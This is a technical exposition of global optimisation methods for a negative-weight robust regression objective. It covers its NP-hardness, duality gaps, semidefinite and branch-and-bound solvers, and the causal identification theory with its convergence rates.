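Every guarantee so far is compatible with ending at b = 3 in the example, where the objective is 16. Descent with small steps ends there from any point to the right of b = 2. From any point to the left, it ends at b = −1/3, where the objective is 7.11. More iterations or a smaller ε only bring the method closer to the point it was already approaching. A larger step can help by accident. With a fixed step size of 0.05, subgradient descent that overshoots b = 3 jumps back by at least 1.3, passes the local maximum at b = 2, and ends near −1/3.

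We can sometimes tell from the weights at a stationary point whether it is a global minimum. At b = −1/3 the subgradient is zero for the weights (16/15, −1/15), and the weighted risk with these weights is 0.8b² + 0.53b + 7.2, a convex function with its minimum at b = −1/3. F_1 is never below this function, so it is never below 7.11, and the point is a global minimum. At b = 3 the corresponding weighted risk is −0.8b² + 4.8b + 8.8, which has its maximum at b = 3 and so gives no lower bound.

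A natural precaution is to start from the group DRO solution, which is easy to find, and raise γ gradually. This works in the two-environment example, where group DRO gives b = 0. It fails in Arjovsky's regression example with k = 10, 20 and 30. As γ grows from zero, the group DRO solution moves continuously along a path of local minima with

b₂ = 40/(1001 + 200γ) and b₁ = 2 − 40b₂.

The objective along this path is 2 − 1600/(1001 + 200γ). Once γ passes about 3, this exceeds 1, the value at the causal predictor (1, 0). But the path's point at each larger γ is still a local minimum. At γ = 4, descent that has followed the path is at about (1.11, 0.022), where the risk at k = −200 is still 48. As γ tends to infinity, the path approaches (2, 0), which ignores X₂ as intended but has twice the causal predictor's risk in every environment.

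Lin and colleagues point out that finding the global minimum of the outer function is NP-hard for the general class. This difficulty is separate from the slow rates above, which are all polynomial in 1/ε. NP-hardness concerns the worst problems in the class, and particular ones can be much easier. For instance, Wang and colleagues prove that every stationary point of NegDRO is globally optimal under their conditions for identifying causal effects.

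Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in 2021 that for problems that are also nonconcave in w, even deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard. Lin and colleagues cite this result as the reason for assuming concavity. Negative weights do not cause this difficulty, because they leave the problem concave in w.

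## Methods that find the global minimum

To show that a predictor is the global minimiser of F_γ, a method must rule out every other predictor, including those far from any it has evaluated. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of environments. With two, a search over a single weight is enough. With any fixed number, a polynomial-time algorithm exists in theory. If the number of environments can grow with the number of covariates, the problem is NP-hard.

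### Hardness with many environments

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. A standard NP-hard problem is max-cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

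Minimising F_γ can solve max-cut. Take a graph with d nodes and adjacency matrix A, where A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. Let t be the largest number of edges at any node, so that Q = A + tI is positive semidefinite. Give one environment the risk R_0(b) = bᵀQb + K, with K ≥ 1, and add an environment for each node j with risk

R_j(b) = R_0(b) + b_j² − 1.

These are possible squared-loss risks, for a response that is uncorrelated with the covariates. They are equal only if every b_j is 1 or −1, so an equal-risk predictor divides the nodes into two groups. Its common risk is

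K + td + 2 × (number of edges) − 4 × (number of edges between the groups),

and the lowest common risk therefore gives the largest cut. In a triangle, for example, the best division cuts two of the three edges, and the risk is K + 4.

This hardness already holds at a finite γ. Let s be the vector of signs of b, and let P be the sum over environments of max_f R_f(b) − R_e(b), so that F_γ(b) = max_e R_e(b) + γP. Each |b_j − s_j| is at most |b_j² − 1|, which is a difference between two risks and so at most P. R_0 lies above its tangent at s, where its partial derivatives are at most 4t in absolute value, so R_0(b) ≥ R_0(s) − 4tdP. If γ ≥ 4td, then F_γ(b) ≥ R_0(s) = F_γ(s), so some vector of signs is a global minimiser.

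The construction uses one more environment than there are covariates. With a fixed number of environments, we can split the problem according to which one is worst. If environment e is worst, F_γ is a single quadratic, which we minimise subject to R_f(b) ≤ R_e(b) for every other f. This gives m quadratic programs with m − 1 constraints each. We can also require the average risk to be no higher than the best value of F_γ found so far, because F_γ is never below the average risk. This constraint is strictly convex if the average Gram matrix is positive definite.

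Bienstock (2014), in *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem*, proves that such programs take polynomial time for any fixed number of constraints if one of them is strictly convex. The algorithm may violate each constraint by a tolerance ε, which adds at most (1 + γm)ε to F_γ. It repeatedly tests whether a system of quadratic equations has a solution. The theorem shows that the hardness comes from the number of environments, but it does not provide a practical solver.

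In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove NP-hardness with only two environments, but for a different kind of invariance. Given a positive definite Gram matrix for each environment and the covariances between the covariates and the response, the problem is to decide whether some subset of the covariates has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both environments. They prove that this is NP-hard by reducing 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, to it. The problem stays NP-hard, under randomised reductions, even if the environments differ enough to identify the causal covariates.

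An example from Gu and colleagues shows that a set of variables can be invariant without giving equal risk across environments. X₁ has variance ½, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance ½, and X₂ is kY plus noise of variance 1, with k = ½ in one environment and k = 2 in the other. Least squares on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, so it counts as an invariant set. But the predictor 0.4X₂ has a risk of 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. With two environments, equal risk is a single quadratic equation in b, whereas their problem requires choosing among 2^d subsets.

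### Two environments

The two-environment problem has no duality gap, even when F_γ is not convex. The proof uses Yuan's lemma, a relative of the S-lemma from control theory, which describes when one quadratic inequality implies another. Song and Xia (2021), in *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma*, give the exact statement. For any symmetric matrices A₁ and A₂, these two conditions are equivalent:

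- for every x, at least one of xᵀA₁x and xᵀA₂x is nonnegative;
- some mixture t₁A₁ + t₂A₂, with nonnegative t₁ and t₂ that sum to 1, is positive semidefinite.

The second condition implies the first. The converse uses Lloyd Dines's 1941 theorem that the points (xᵀA₁x, xᵀA₂x) form a convex set in the plane. Under the first condition, this set does not meet the region where both coordinates are negative, so a straight line separates the two. The line's direction gives t₁ and t₂.

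To apply the lemma, let v be the minimum of F_γ, and let q₁ = (1 + γ)R_1 − γR_2 and q₂ = (1 + γ)R_2 − γR_1 be the weighted risks at the two corners of W_γ. F_γ is the larger of q₁ and q₂, so at every b at least one of q₁(b) − v and q₂(b) − v is nonnegative. Replacing b with b/s and multiplying by s² turns these into quadratic forms in the d + 1 variables (b, s). At every point with s ≠ 0, at least one of the forms is nonnegative, and by continuity the same holds at s = 0. By the lemma, some mixture t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ is at least v for every b. This mixture is a weighted sum of R_1 and R_2 with weights in W_γ, so the max-min value is at least v. It cannot exceed the min-max value, which is v, so the two are equal.

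We can therefore choose the weights first. For each weight w on environment 1, let φ(w) be the minimum over b of wR_1(b) + (1 − w)R_2(b). If the weighted Gram matrix is positive definite, we can find φ(w) by solving one linear system. If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, φ(w) is −∞. The function φ is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in w, so a one-dimensional search finds its maximum.

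For R_1(b) = b² + 7 and R_2(b) = 4(b − 1)² at γ = 1, φ is 7 at w = 1 and 6 at w = 1.2, and it falls to −∞ as w approaches 4/3. Its maximum is 64/9, at weights 16/15 and −1/15, which were used earlier to confirm that b = −1/3 is the global minimiser. The search never reaches the false minimum at b = 3.

With two environments, the zero gap also means that weights too negative for convexity can be removed from W_γ without changing the minimum value. The remaining weights, whose weighted Gram matrices are positive semidefinite, form an interval. The worst case over them is the larger of two convex quadratics, one for each end, so the new problem is convex. In the example, w now ranges from −1 to 4/3 instead of from −1 to 2. The new objective is the straight line 8b/3 + 8 between b = −1/3 and b = 3, where it passes under the hump in F_1, and it equals F_1 elsewhere.

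The convex objective can have extra minimisers, though. If R_1(b) = b² + 7 and R_2(b) = 4b² + 4, the convex objective at γ = 1 is 8 for every b between −1 and 1. A solver might return b = 0, where F_1 is 10. The remedy is to move in a direction along which the weighted risk has no curvature and does not increase, until the two risks are equal. Here this leads to b = 1 or b = −1, where F_1 is 8.

Wang and Kılınç-Karzan (2019), in *The Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, develop this approach for the closely related problem of minimising one quadratic subject to a bound on another. Their algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of nonzero matrix entries and to 1/√ε, apart from logarithms and condition numbers. Most of the computation goes into finding the ends of the interval, which is a generalised eigenvalue problem.

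A problem with several environments also reduces to the two-environment case when the risks have the form R_e(b) = R_0(b) + s_e D(b), where only the number s_e changes between environments. Any weighted risk is then R_0 + sD, where s is the weighted sum of the s_e. The adversary only chooses s from an interval, so F_γ is again the larger of two quadratics. *An extension of Yuan's Lemma and its applications in optimization*, a 2017 paper, covers this case by extending the lemma to any number of forms that are combinations of two.

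### A duality gap with three environments

The argument can fail as soon as there are three environments. Take one coefficient, γ = 1, and the risks

R_1(b) = b² + 7, R_2(b) = 2(b − 1)², R_3(b) = 2(b + 1)².

The worst environment has weight 3 and each of the others has weight −1. Environment 1 is worst between b = −1 and b = 1, where F_1(b) = 17 − b². Outside this interval, F_1(b) = 3b² + 16|b| − 3. The min-max value is therefore 16, at b = 1 and b = −1.

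To find the max-min value, we can give environments 2 and 3 the same weight, because swapping them only reverses the sign of b. If environment 1 has weight w, the weighted risk is (2 − w)b² + 2 + 5w. Its minimum over b is 2 + 5w for w ≤ 2 and −∞ for larger w. The best weights are therefore (2, −½, −½), which give a max-min value of 12 and a duality gap of 4.

A learner who could choose b at random would close this gap. If b is √5 or −√5 with equal probability, the expected risk is 12 in all three environments, so the worst weighted sum is also 12. No single value of b achieves this. In general, the max-min value is a lower bound that may be attainable only by choosing b at random.

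With two environments, randomisation never helps. The reason is a geometric fact, for which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a complete proof in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*. For any two quadratic functions, the pairs of values they can take, together with all pairs at least as large in both coordinates, form a convex set. So for any average of two attainable pairs, some single b does at least as well in both coordinates. The corresponding set for three quadratics need not be convex.

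Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications*, give the exact condition for it to be convex for three quadratics without linear terms. Either some nonnegative combination of the three matrices, with weights not all zero, is positive semidefinite, or all three quadratics are negative in a common direction. The first of these always holds for F_γ, because the equal mixture of the weighted risks at the three corners is the average risk, which is convex. Three environments therefore have no gap if their risks have no linear terms, or if a single shift of b removes all the linear terms. But such a shift exists only if some predictor is best in every environment, and then there is little reason to use negative weights.

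With four environments, a gap can appear even without linear terms. For example, in the max-cut construction for a triangle, the minimum of F_γ is K + 4 when γ is at least 24, while the max-min value is K + 3.

### Solving for the weights first

Finding the max-min value is a convex problem even with many environments. A weighted risk is at least v for every b exactly when a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix built from the weighted second moments and v is positive semidefinite. Maximising v over the weights in W_γ subject to this condition is a semidefinite program with m + 1 unknowns. If m is at most d, an interior-point solver needs on the order of md³ + m²d² operations per iteration, which is routine for a few environments and several hundred covariates.

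The result is often enough to prove that the gap is zero. Suppose the Gram matrix at the best weights w* is positive definite, so that the weighted risk has a unique minimiser b̂. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the max-min objective at w* has entries R_e(b̂). Since w* maximises this concave objective, no permitted weights give b̂ a higher weighted risk than w* does. F_γ(b̂) therefore equals the lower bound, and b̂ is a global minimiser. A gap is possible only if the Gram matrix at the best weights is singular, as at (2, −½, −½), where the weighted risk is the constant 12.

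This approach succeeds in Arjovsky's regression example, where raising γ gradually from the group DRO solution fails. At γ = 4, the adversary can put weights 3, −3 and 1 on the environments with k = 10, 20 and 30. Both Σ_e w_e k_e and Σ_e w_e k_e² are then zero, so the weighted risk is

(1 − b₁)² + 1 + b₂².

This is the risk in an environment with k = 0, where X₂ is pure noise. Its minimum is 1, at the causal predictor (1, 0), and F_4 is also 1 there, so the causal predictor is the global minimiser. The gap in this example is zero for every γ ≥ 0.

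If there is a gap, Jean Lasserre's hierarchy of semidefinite programs, introduced in 2001, can tighten the lower bound. It looks for an algebraic identity that proves the bound. In the three-environment example, consider the region where environment 1 is worst. There F_1(b) = 17 − b², and the risk differences g₂ = R_1 − R_2 = (1 + b)(5 − b) and g₃ = R_1 − R_3 = (1 − b)(5 + b) are both nonnegative. The first level of the hierarchy multiplies them by constants and finds

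17 − b² = 12 + ½g₂ + ½g₃,

which proves the bound of 12. The second level also allows squares of polynomials as multipliers:

17 − b² = 16 + [(1 + b)²g₃ + (1 − b)²g₂ + 2(1 − b²)²]/12.

Every term in the square brackets is nonnegative in the region, so this proves the exact bound of 16. Outside the region, where |b| ≥ 1, the formula 3b² + 16|b| − 3 is also at least 16.

If the constraints include a bound on the size of b, Lasserre's lower bounds converge to the true minimum as the level rises, but the computation also grows quickly. With 31 covariates, as in the intensive-care data that Shen and colleagues used, the second level involves a matrix with 528 rows and about 52,000 distinct moments. A standard interior-point solver would need about 22 gigabytes just to store its main linear system. The third level has more than two million moments.

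### The difference-of-convex algorithm

An option that needs less computation is to write F_γ as one convex function minus another, γ Σ_e R_e(b). The difference-of-convex algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current predictor and minimises the resulting convex function, with no step size to choose. *Improved convergence rates for the Difference-of-Convex algorithm* (2024) describes these two steps and the conditions under which the objective decreases at every iteration. F_γ never increases, because the tangent lies below the subtracted function, so the resulting convex function lies above F_γ and touches it at the current predictor.

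In the two-environment example at γ = 1, each iteration multiplies the distance from the local maximum at b = 2 by 5/3, until the predictor reaches b = 3 or b = −1/3. From b = 2.1 the iterates are about 2.17, 2.28, 2.46, 2.77 and 3. If the algorithm starts at b = 3, it stays there. The method is therefore only local, even though each step solves its convex problem globally.

Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm (DCA)*, prove that for certain classes of problems the gradient norm falls in proportion to 1/√N over N iterations. They also give an example where it falls no faster.

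Under squared loss, the algorithm can stop only at stationary points of F_γ, because the subtracted function is smooth. Under absolute loss, the subtracted function can have kinks, and the usual stopping condition can then hold at points that are not stationary. *A Unified Framework for Solving a General Class of Nonconvexly Regularized Convex Models* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which |x|, written as a difference of convex functions, meets the condition at x = 1. One way to produce this is to write |x| as (|x| + |x − 1|) − |x − 1|. Both functions have kinks at x = 1, which allow the condition to hold there even though |x| has slope 1.

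### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can certify a global minimum even if there is a duality gap. It divides the space of predictors into regions and computes a lower bound on the objective in each. If a region's lower bound is at least as high as the objective's value at a known predictor, the region contains nothing better and the search discards it. Otherwise the search splits the region and repeats. The difference-of-convex algorithm is useful for finding good predictors early. The lower bound has to be quick to compute because, as *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) notes, computing the exact minimum in a region is often as hard as the original problem.

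The difference-of-convex form of F_γ gives a lower bound on any interval. The subtracted sum of risks lies below its chord, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, so subtracting the chord instead gives a convex function that is never above F_γ. *An ellipsoidal branch and bound algorithm for global optimization* (Hager, 2009) uses the same idea on ellipsoids, replacing the concave part of the objective with a linear function that lies below it.

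In the two-environment example at γ = 1, the subtracted function is 5b² − 8b + 11. On the interval from 1 to 2.5 its chord is 9.5b − 1.5. Environment 1 is worst there, so the convex lower bound is

3(b² + 7) − 9.5b + 1.5,

which has a minimum of 14.98 at b ≈ 1.58. Suppose a local method has already found b = −1/3, with a value of 64/9, or about 7.11. Splitting at this point gives four intervals:

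| Interval | Lower bound on F_1 |
|---|---|
| −1.4 to −1/3 | 7.11 |
| −1/3 to 1 | 7.11 |
| 1 to 2.5 | 14.98 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 13.5 |

Outside these intervals, the average risk and F_1 are both above 16. The bounds equal 64/9 on the first two intervals and are far above it on the last two. Solving four small convex problems therefore proves that the global minimum is at b = −1/3.

With several coefficients, we can rotate the coordinates so that the subtracted quadratic becomes a sum of one-variable squares, then replace each square with its chord. Halving the width of a box in every coordinate divides the largest chord error by four but produces 2^d boxes. With 31 covariates, one halving gives more than two billion boxes. A good solver avoids most of them by splitting one coordinate at a time and discarding regions early, but the worst-case time is still exponential in d.

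Only directions in which the objective can curve downward need splitting, since a convex solver can handle the others. The number of downward-curving directions may therefore matter more than the number of covariates. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (2019) gives a related result. Maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time if the rank of the quadratic's matrix is fixed.

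General-purpose solvers can also work on the m quadratic programs, one for each possible worst environment, but their speed depends heavily on how well they exploit the problem's structure. Das Gupta, Van Parys and Ryu (2022), in *Branch-and-Bound Performance Estimation Programming*, used nonconvex quadratic programs to design optimisation algorithms. Their customised branch and bound cut solution times from hours to seconds and from weeks to minutes, compared with off-the-shelf solvers. The programs in that paper are not instances of F_γ, so the same gains are not guaranteed here.

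### Choosing a mixture in function space

Group DRO with neural networks is also nonconvex, but in this case because the loss is not convex in the network's parameters. In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) avoid this by optimising over all bounded prediction functions instead. The loss is convex in the predictions, and they prove that the resulting problem has no duality gap. The best mixture of environments is the one whose lowest achievable risk is highest. Under squared loss this risk is the average conditional variance of Y given X, which is concave in the mixture weights.

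MixMax first fits a predictor f_e in each environment and, if the covariate distributions differ, estimates their densities p_e(x). The best predictor for a mixture with weights w is then

f_w(x) = Σ_e w_e p_e(x) f_e(x) / Σ_e w_e p_e(x).

The method adjusts the weights to raise the risk of f_w, then either trains a new model on the chosen mixture or uses f_w itself. It was tested with XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree algorithm, on variations of an income dataset and a dataset of face annotations. When the label frequencies shifted moderately, the method improved relative accuracy by 2.3–5.9% over balancing the data.

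The method relies on nonnegative weights, because negative weights can make the denominator of f_w(x) negative for some x. At those points, the formula gives the prediction that *maximises* the weighted squared loss, and the minimiser is at the edge of the permitted range. This problem does not arise under squared loss if the covariates have the same distribution in every environment. The denominator is then the common density for any weights that sum to 1, and F_γ is convex in the predictions for every γ. The method can still fail with cross-entropy loss in that case, because the weighted probability of a label can be negative.

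### Objectives without false minima

Gradient methods can find the global minimum of a nonconvex function if it has no other stationary points. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition guarantees this for a smooth function F with minimum F*. It requires some μ > 0 such that

‖∇F(b)‖² ≥ 2μ[F(b) − F*] for every b.

Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable step size shrinks the gap F(b) − F* by at least a constant factor at every step, and Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues prove a similar rate for the difference-of-convex algorithm. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition extends the inequality to other powers of the gap and to nondifferentiable functions.

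Hidden convexity is another such property. Here it means that an invertible change of variables makes the objective convex, which differs from its meaning in work on sets of quadratics. In the two-environment example with γ = ½, F_γ is not convex, but it falls until b = −1/3 and rises after that. Let u be F_γ(b) − 64/9 for b ≥ −1/3 and 64/9 − F_γ(b) for b < −1/3. The objective is then 64/9 + |u|, which is convex in u.

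An algorithm can find the global minimum without being given the change of variables. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives methods that use only function values and subgradients in the original variables, and that also handle hidden convex constraints. They come within ε of the global minimum value after about 1/ε³ evaluations, or about 1/ε for smooth problems, ignoring logarithmic factors. Similar results exist for games. According to *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025), Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras gave the first convergence guarantees for gradient descent-ascent when hidden changes of variables make the objective convex for one player and concave for the other.

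None of these conditions holds in the two-environment example at γ = 1. A continuous change of variables with a continuous inverse cannot remove the false minimum at b = 3, and the gradient conditions fail at that point because zero is a subgradient. Any guarantee for F_γ must therefore use more information about how the environments differ. Wang and colleagues review these conditions and write that, to their knowledge, their problem satisfies none of them. Their guarantee for NegDRO relies directly on their causal assumptions.

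## A setting in which every stationary point is close to the causal answer

The false minimum in the two-environment example arises because the risks, b² + 7 and 4(b − 1)², have their minima at different values of b. In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, each risk is the sum of a function shared by all environments and a bowl that varies between environments but is always centred on the causal predictor. F_γ can still be nonconvex, but when γ is large, all its stationary points lie near the causal predictor.

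### Shifts added to the covariates

The model has one equation for the response and one for the covariates. In environment e,

Y = β*ᵀX + η_Y,

X = αY + BX + η_X + δ_e.

The analyst wants to estimate β*, the vector of the covariates' direct effects on Y. The vector α holds the effects of Y on the covariates, and the matrix B holds the covariates' effects on one another. No variable affects itself through a loop. The noise terms η_Y and η_X have the same joint distribution in every environment, and they may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders.

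The environments differ only through δ_e, a shift added to the covariates. Raising a covariate by a fixed amount changes the mean of δ_e, and disturbing it at random changes the variance. The shift is uncorrelated with the noise and does not affect Y directly. The causal predictor therefore has the same risk, σ² = E[η_Y²], in every environment. This equal residual variance is the invariance assumption that defines NegDRO's target.

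To find the risk of any other predictor, substitute the first equation into the second and solve for X. The result is X = L(ξ + δ_e), where ξ = αη_Y + η_X and L = (I − B − αβ*ᵀ)⁻¹. The prediction error is then

Y − bᵀX = η_Y − uᵀ(ξ + δ_e), where u = Lᵀ(b − β*).

Since L is invertible, u is zero only at the causal predictor. Squaring the error and taking expectations gives

R_e(b) = σ² − 2hᵀu + uᵀ(H + D_e)u,

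with h = E[η_Y ξ], H = E[ξξᵀ] and D_e = E[δ_e δ_eᵀ]. Only D_e depends on the environment.

The vector h biases ordinary regression. It is usually nonzero if some covariates are effects of Y or share a hidden cause with it. If h = 0, the risk in every environment is lowest at β*, and least squares on any one dataset is enough to estimate β*.

### Which shifts identify the causal effect

NegDRO with a large γ searches for a predictor with equal risks across environments, so β* should be the only such predictor. Wang and colleagues show that it is if there are two disjoint groups of environments for which a weighted average of D_e over one group minus a weighted average over the other is positive definite. The weights within each group are nonnegative and sum to 1.

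To prove this, suppose b has equal risks. Then uᵀD_e u is the same in every environment, so replacing D_e with either of the two weighted averages gives the same value. The difference between the two averaged matrices is positive definite, so u = 0.

The analyst doesn't need to know the groups or the weights in advance. The condition holds, for example, if one environment is left untouched and each covariate is shifted in at least one of the others, with independent shifts. If the model is right, the analyst can also check the condition from the covariates alone. The Gram matrices satisfy G_e − G_f = L(D_e − D_f)Lᵀ, so one weighted average of the D_e strictly exceeds another exactly when the corresponding averages of the Gram matrices do.

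With two environments, each group has one member, and the condition is that D_1 − D_2 or D_2 − D_1 is positive definite. The risk difference R_1 − R_2 = uᵀ(D_1 − D_2)u then never changes sign, so one environment's risk is at least as high as the other's for every predictor, and F_γ is a convex quadratic for every γ. Under this condition, nonconvexity can therefore appear only with three or more environments.

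Wang and colleagues call the condition nearly necessary, and prove that it is necessary when each environment shifts at most one covariate. For example, if three environments have D_e equal to diag(1, 0, 0), diag(0, 1, 0) and diag(0, 0, 1), the risks are equal whenever u₁, u₂ and u₃ have the same absolute value, which is true of infinitely many predictors. Adding an environment in which no covariate shifts removes this ambiguity.

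The condition isn't necessary in general, though. Take two covariates and three environments:

- the first has D_1 = diag(2, 0);
- the second applies the same random shock of variance 1 to both covariates, so all four entries of D_2 are 1;
- the third has independent shocks, so D_3 = diag(1, 1).

The diagonal entries of each matrix sum to 2, as do those of every weighted average of the matrices, so no average can strictly exceed another. Yet the risks are equal only if u₁² = u₂² and u₁u₂ = 0, and only the causal predictor satisfies both conditions.

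### Three environments and a nonconvex objective

One of the examples in Wang and colleagues has three covariates and three environments with

D_1 = diag(3, 3, 0), D_2 = diag(0, 0, 3), D_3 = diag(1, 1, 1).

None of these matrices exceeds another in every direction, but the average of D_1 and D_2 is 1.5 times the identity, which exceeds D_3. Let H be the identity and h = 0.

Write s = u₁² + u₂² and t = u₃². The three bowls are then 3s, 3t and s + t, and the third is never the largest. At γ = 1, the excess of F_1 over its value at the causal predictor is

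12 max(s, t) − 3(s + t).

The excess is 6 at u = (1, 0, 1) and at u = (1, 0, −1), but 9 at their midpoint, (1, 0, 0). A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints, so F_1 is not convex.

The objective has no false minimum either. The excess is positive for every nonzero u because s + t is at most 2 max(s, t). Doubling u multiplies the excess by four, so the objective rises along every straight line out of the causal predictor. From any other point, a small step towards the causal predictor lowers the objective, so no other point is stationary. The humps appear on paths that cross these lines, where they can't trap a descent method.

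This example isolates the geometry but gives no reason to use NegDRO, since ordinary regression already succeeds when h = 0. Suppose now that a hidden confounder makes h = (½, 0, 0), with σ² = 1. The excess becomes

−u₁ + 12 max(s, t) − 3(s + t),

and the causal predictor is no longer stationary. The global minimum is at two points, u = (1/12, 0, 1/12) and u = (1/12, 0, −1/12), where the excess is −1/24. Between them is a third stationary point, u = (1/18, 0, 0), where it is −1/36. This is a saddle point, and not a global minimum. All three points are near the causal predictor, and the saddle point is the nearest.

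### Bounding the distance by the gradient

The general theorem bounds the distance between any predictor b and β* in terms of the slope of the objective at b. Let N = 1 + γm, and let Φ = F_γ/N be the rescaled objective. The adversary's weights on the risks in Φ sum to 1/N, so the parts of the risk that all environments share shrink as γ grows, while differences between the D_e do not. The proof in Wang and colleagues has three steps, given here for Φ without smoothing.

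**Step 1: write the objective in terms of its slope.** Let g be a gradient of Φ at b, or a subgradient if environments tie. In the product (b − β*)ᵀg, every quadratic term of Φ appears twice and every linear term once. Halving the product therefore recovers the quadratic part exactly, and

Φ(b) = ½(b − β*)ᵀg + (σ² − hᵀu)/N.

**Step 2: bound the objective from below.** The adversary's best choice is at least as good as any particular choice. Under the identification condition, there are nonnegative weights w⁰ that sum to 1 and a number λ > 0 such that Σ_e w⁰_e D_e exceeds the plain average of the D_e by at least λ in every direction. Using these weights gives

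Φ(b) ≥ (σ² − 2hᵀu)/N + λ‖u‖².

**Step 3: combine the two.** The constant σ²/N cancels, which leaves

λ‖u‖² ≤ ½(b − β*)ᵀg + hᵀu/N.

The left side grows with the square of the distance from the causal predictor, and the right side grows only in proportion to it. Dividing by the distance gives

‖b − β*‖ ≤ (C/λ)(1/N + ‖g‖),

where C depends on L and h but not on γ. At a stationary point g = 0, so ‖u‖ ≤ ‖h‖/(λN). The global minimiser is itself stationary, so it obeys the same bound.

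In the example with a confounder, λ = 1/6, and exact calculation gives these distances ‖u‖ from the causal predictor:

| γ | Global minimisers | Saddle point | Bound for stationary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The objective is convex up to γ = ¼ and nonconvex above that. Within the convex range, the minimiser's distance falls from 0.125 at γ = 0 to about 0.095 as γ approaches ¼. Just above ¼ it jumps to about 0.135, because the minimisers gain a component in u₃, and then falls towards zero. Keeping γ small enough for convexity would therefore leave at least three quarters of the group DRO error.

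The proof shows that every stationary point is within a distance of order 1/(γm) of β*. Wang and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that any stationary point is globally optimal, but the saddle point in the example shows that this is not literally true at a finite γ. For someone who wants the causal effect, the distance bound is just as useful as global optimality. The two statements agree when h = 0, where the bound is zero, and in the limit of large γ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that β* need not minimise the objective at a finite γ, and they give this as a reason why gradient-dominance conditions such as Polyak–Łojasiewicz might not hold.

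The argument also covers more cases than the theorem states. Step 2 uses the same weights w⁰ for every predictor, but the weights could depend on u. The step only requires that, for each u, the largest of the numbers uᵀD_e u exceeds their average by at least λ‖u‖². Some positive λ satisfies this whenever β* is the only predictor with equal risks in all environments. The three environments with equal diagonal sums therefore have no distant false minimum either, although they fail the identification condition.

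### A smoothed algorithm and its rates

F_γ has kinks where environments tie, so Wang and colleagues first analyse a smoothed version. They subtract a ridge penalty μ‖w‖² from the adversary's objective, with w restricted to the ordinary simplex after rescaling:

Φ_μ(b) = max over w of Σ_e (w_e − γ/N) R_e(b) − μ‖w‖².

The best weights are now unique, and the objective has a gradient everywhere. Each iteration has two parts:

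- compute the m risks and find the best weights, which amounts to dividing the risks by 2μ and projecting the result onto the simplex;
- take a gradient step in b with those weights held fixed.

After T iterations, the algorithm returns the predictor at which the gradient was smallest.

The penalty adds an error of order √μ to the bound on ‖b − β*‖. A smaller μ reduces this error but lets the weights change more abruptly, which requires smaller steps. If M bounds the curvature of the risks, the recommended step size is 1/(2M + 2M²/μ). Setting μ in proportion to M/√T balances the two effects. With n samples in the smallest environment and a fixed number of covariates, the final error is of order

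1/(γm) + T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/4).

This result requires light-tailed (sub-Gaussian) noise. The iterates must also stay in a bounded region, as in the general theory for squared loss.

A second algorithm takes subgradient steps directly on Φ, without the penalty. It computes the proximal point of each iterate to measure progress near kinks, and returns the iterate closest to its own proximal point. It has the same rates as the first algorithm.

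The sample-size term shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for most regression estimates, whose errors are of order n^(−1/2). The rate is slower here because, near the causal predictor, the difference between two environments' risks is uᵀ(D_e − D_f)u, which is proportional to the square of the distance from that predictor. Sampling noise in the risks is of order n^(−1/2), so it can hide any error up to about n^(−1/4).

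Simulations by Wang and colleagues agree with this rate. They used four environments and 5, 20 or 50 covariates. With γ = 20, the error fell roughly as 0.8n^(−1/4) as the number of samples per environment, n, rose from 500 to 20,000. With 20,000 samples and γ between 0 and 25, the error was close to 0.09/(1 + 4γ) + 0.05. By γ = 5, the first term is below 0.005, and nearly all the remaining error comes from sampling.

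### When some covariates are never shifted

The identification condition requires shifts in every direction, which may be too expensive or unethical to produce. Wang and colleagues show that, under two further assumptions, it is enough to shift the direct effects of Y:

- there are no hidden confounders, so η_Y and η_X are uncorrelated;
- in each environment, the shifts to the direct effects of Y are uncorrelated with the shifts to the other covariates.

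Many predictors may then have equal risks across environments, but the causal predictor has the lowest common risk among them. If a predictor has equal risks, the components of u that belong to the direct effects of Y must be zero. Without confounders, h is nonzero only in those components, so hᵀu = 0. The common risk is therefore σ² plus a quadratic that is positive unless u = 0.

Here NegDRO's minimisation matters, not just the equal-risk requirement. The practical limitation is that the analyst has to be confident that the experiments shifted all the direct effects of Y without yet knowing which covariates are causes of Y and which are effects.

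The guarantee also becomes much weaker. For an error of ε, with fixed numbers of environments and covariates, the theorems ask for the following orders of magnitude:

| Requirement | Shifts in every direction | Shifts only to the direct effects of Y |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 1/ε | 1/ε⁴ |
| Samples per environment | 1/ε⁴ | more than 1/ε⁸ |
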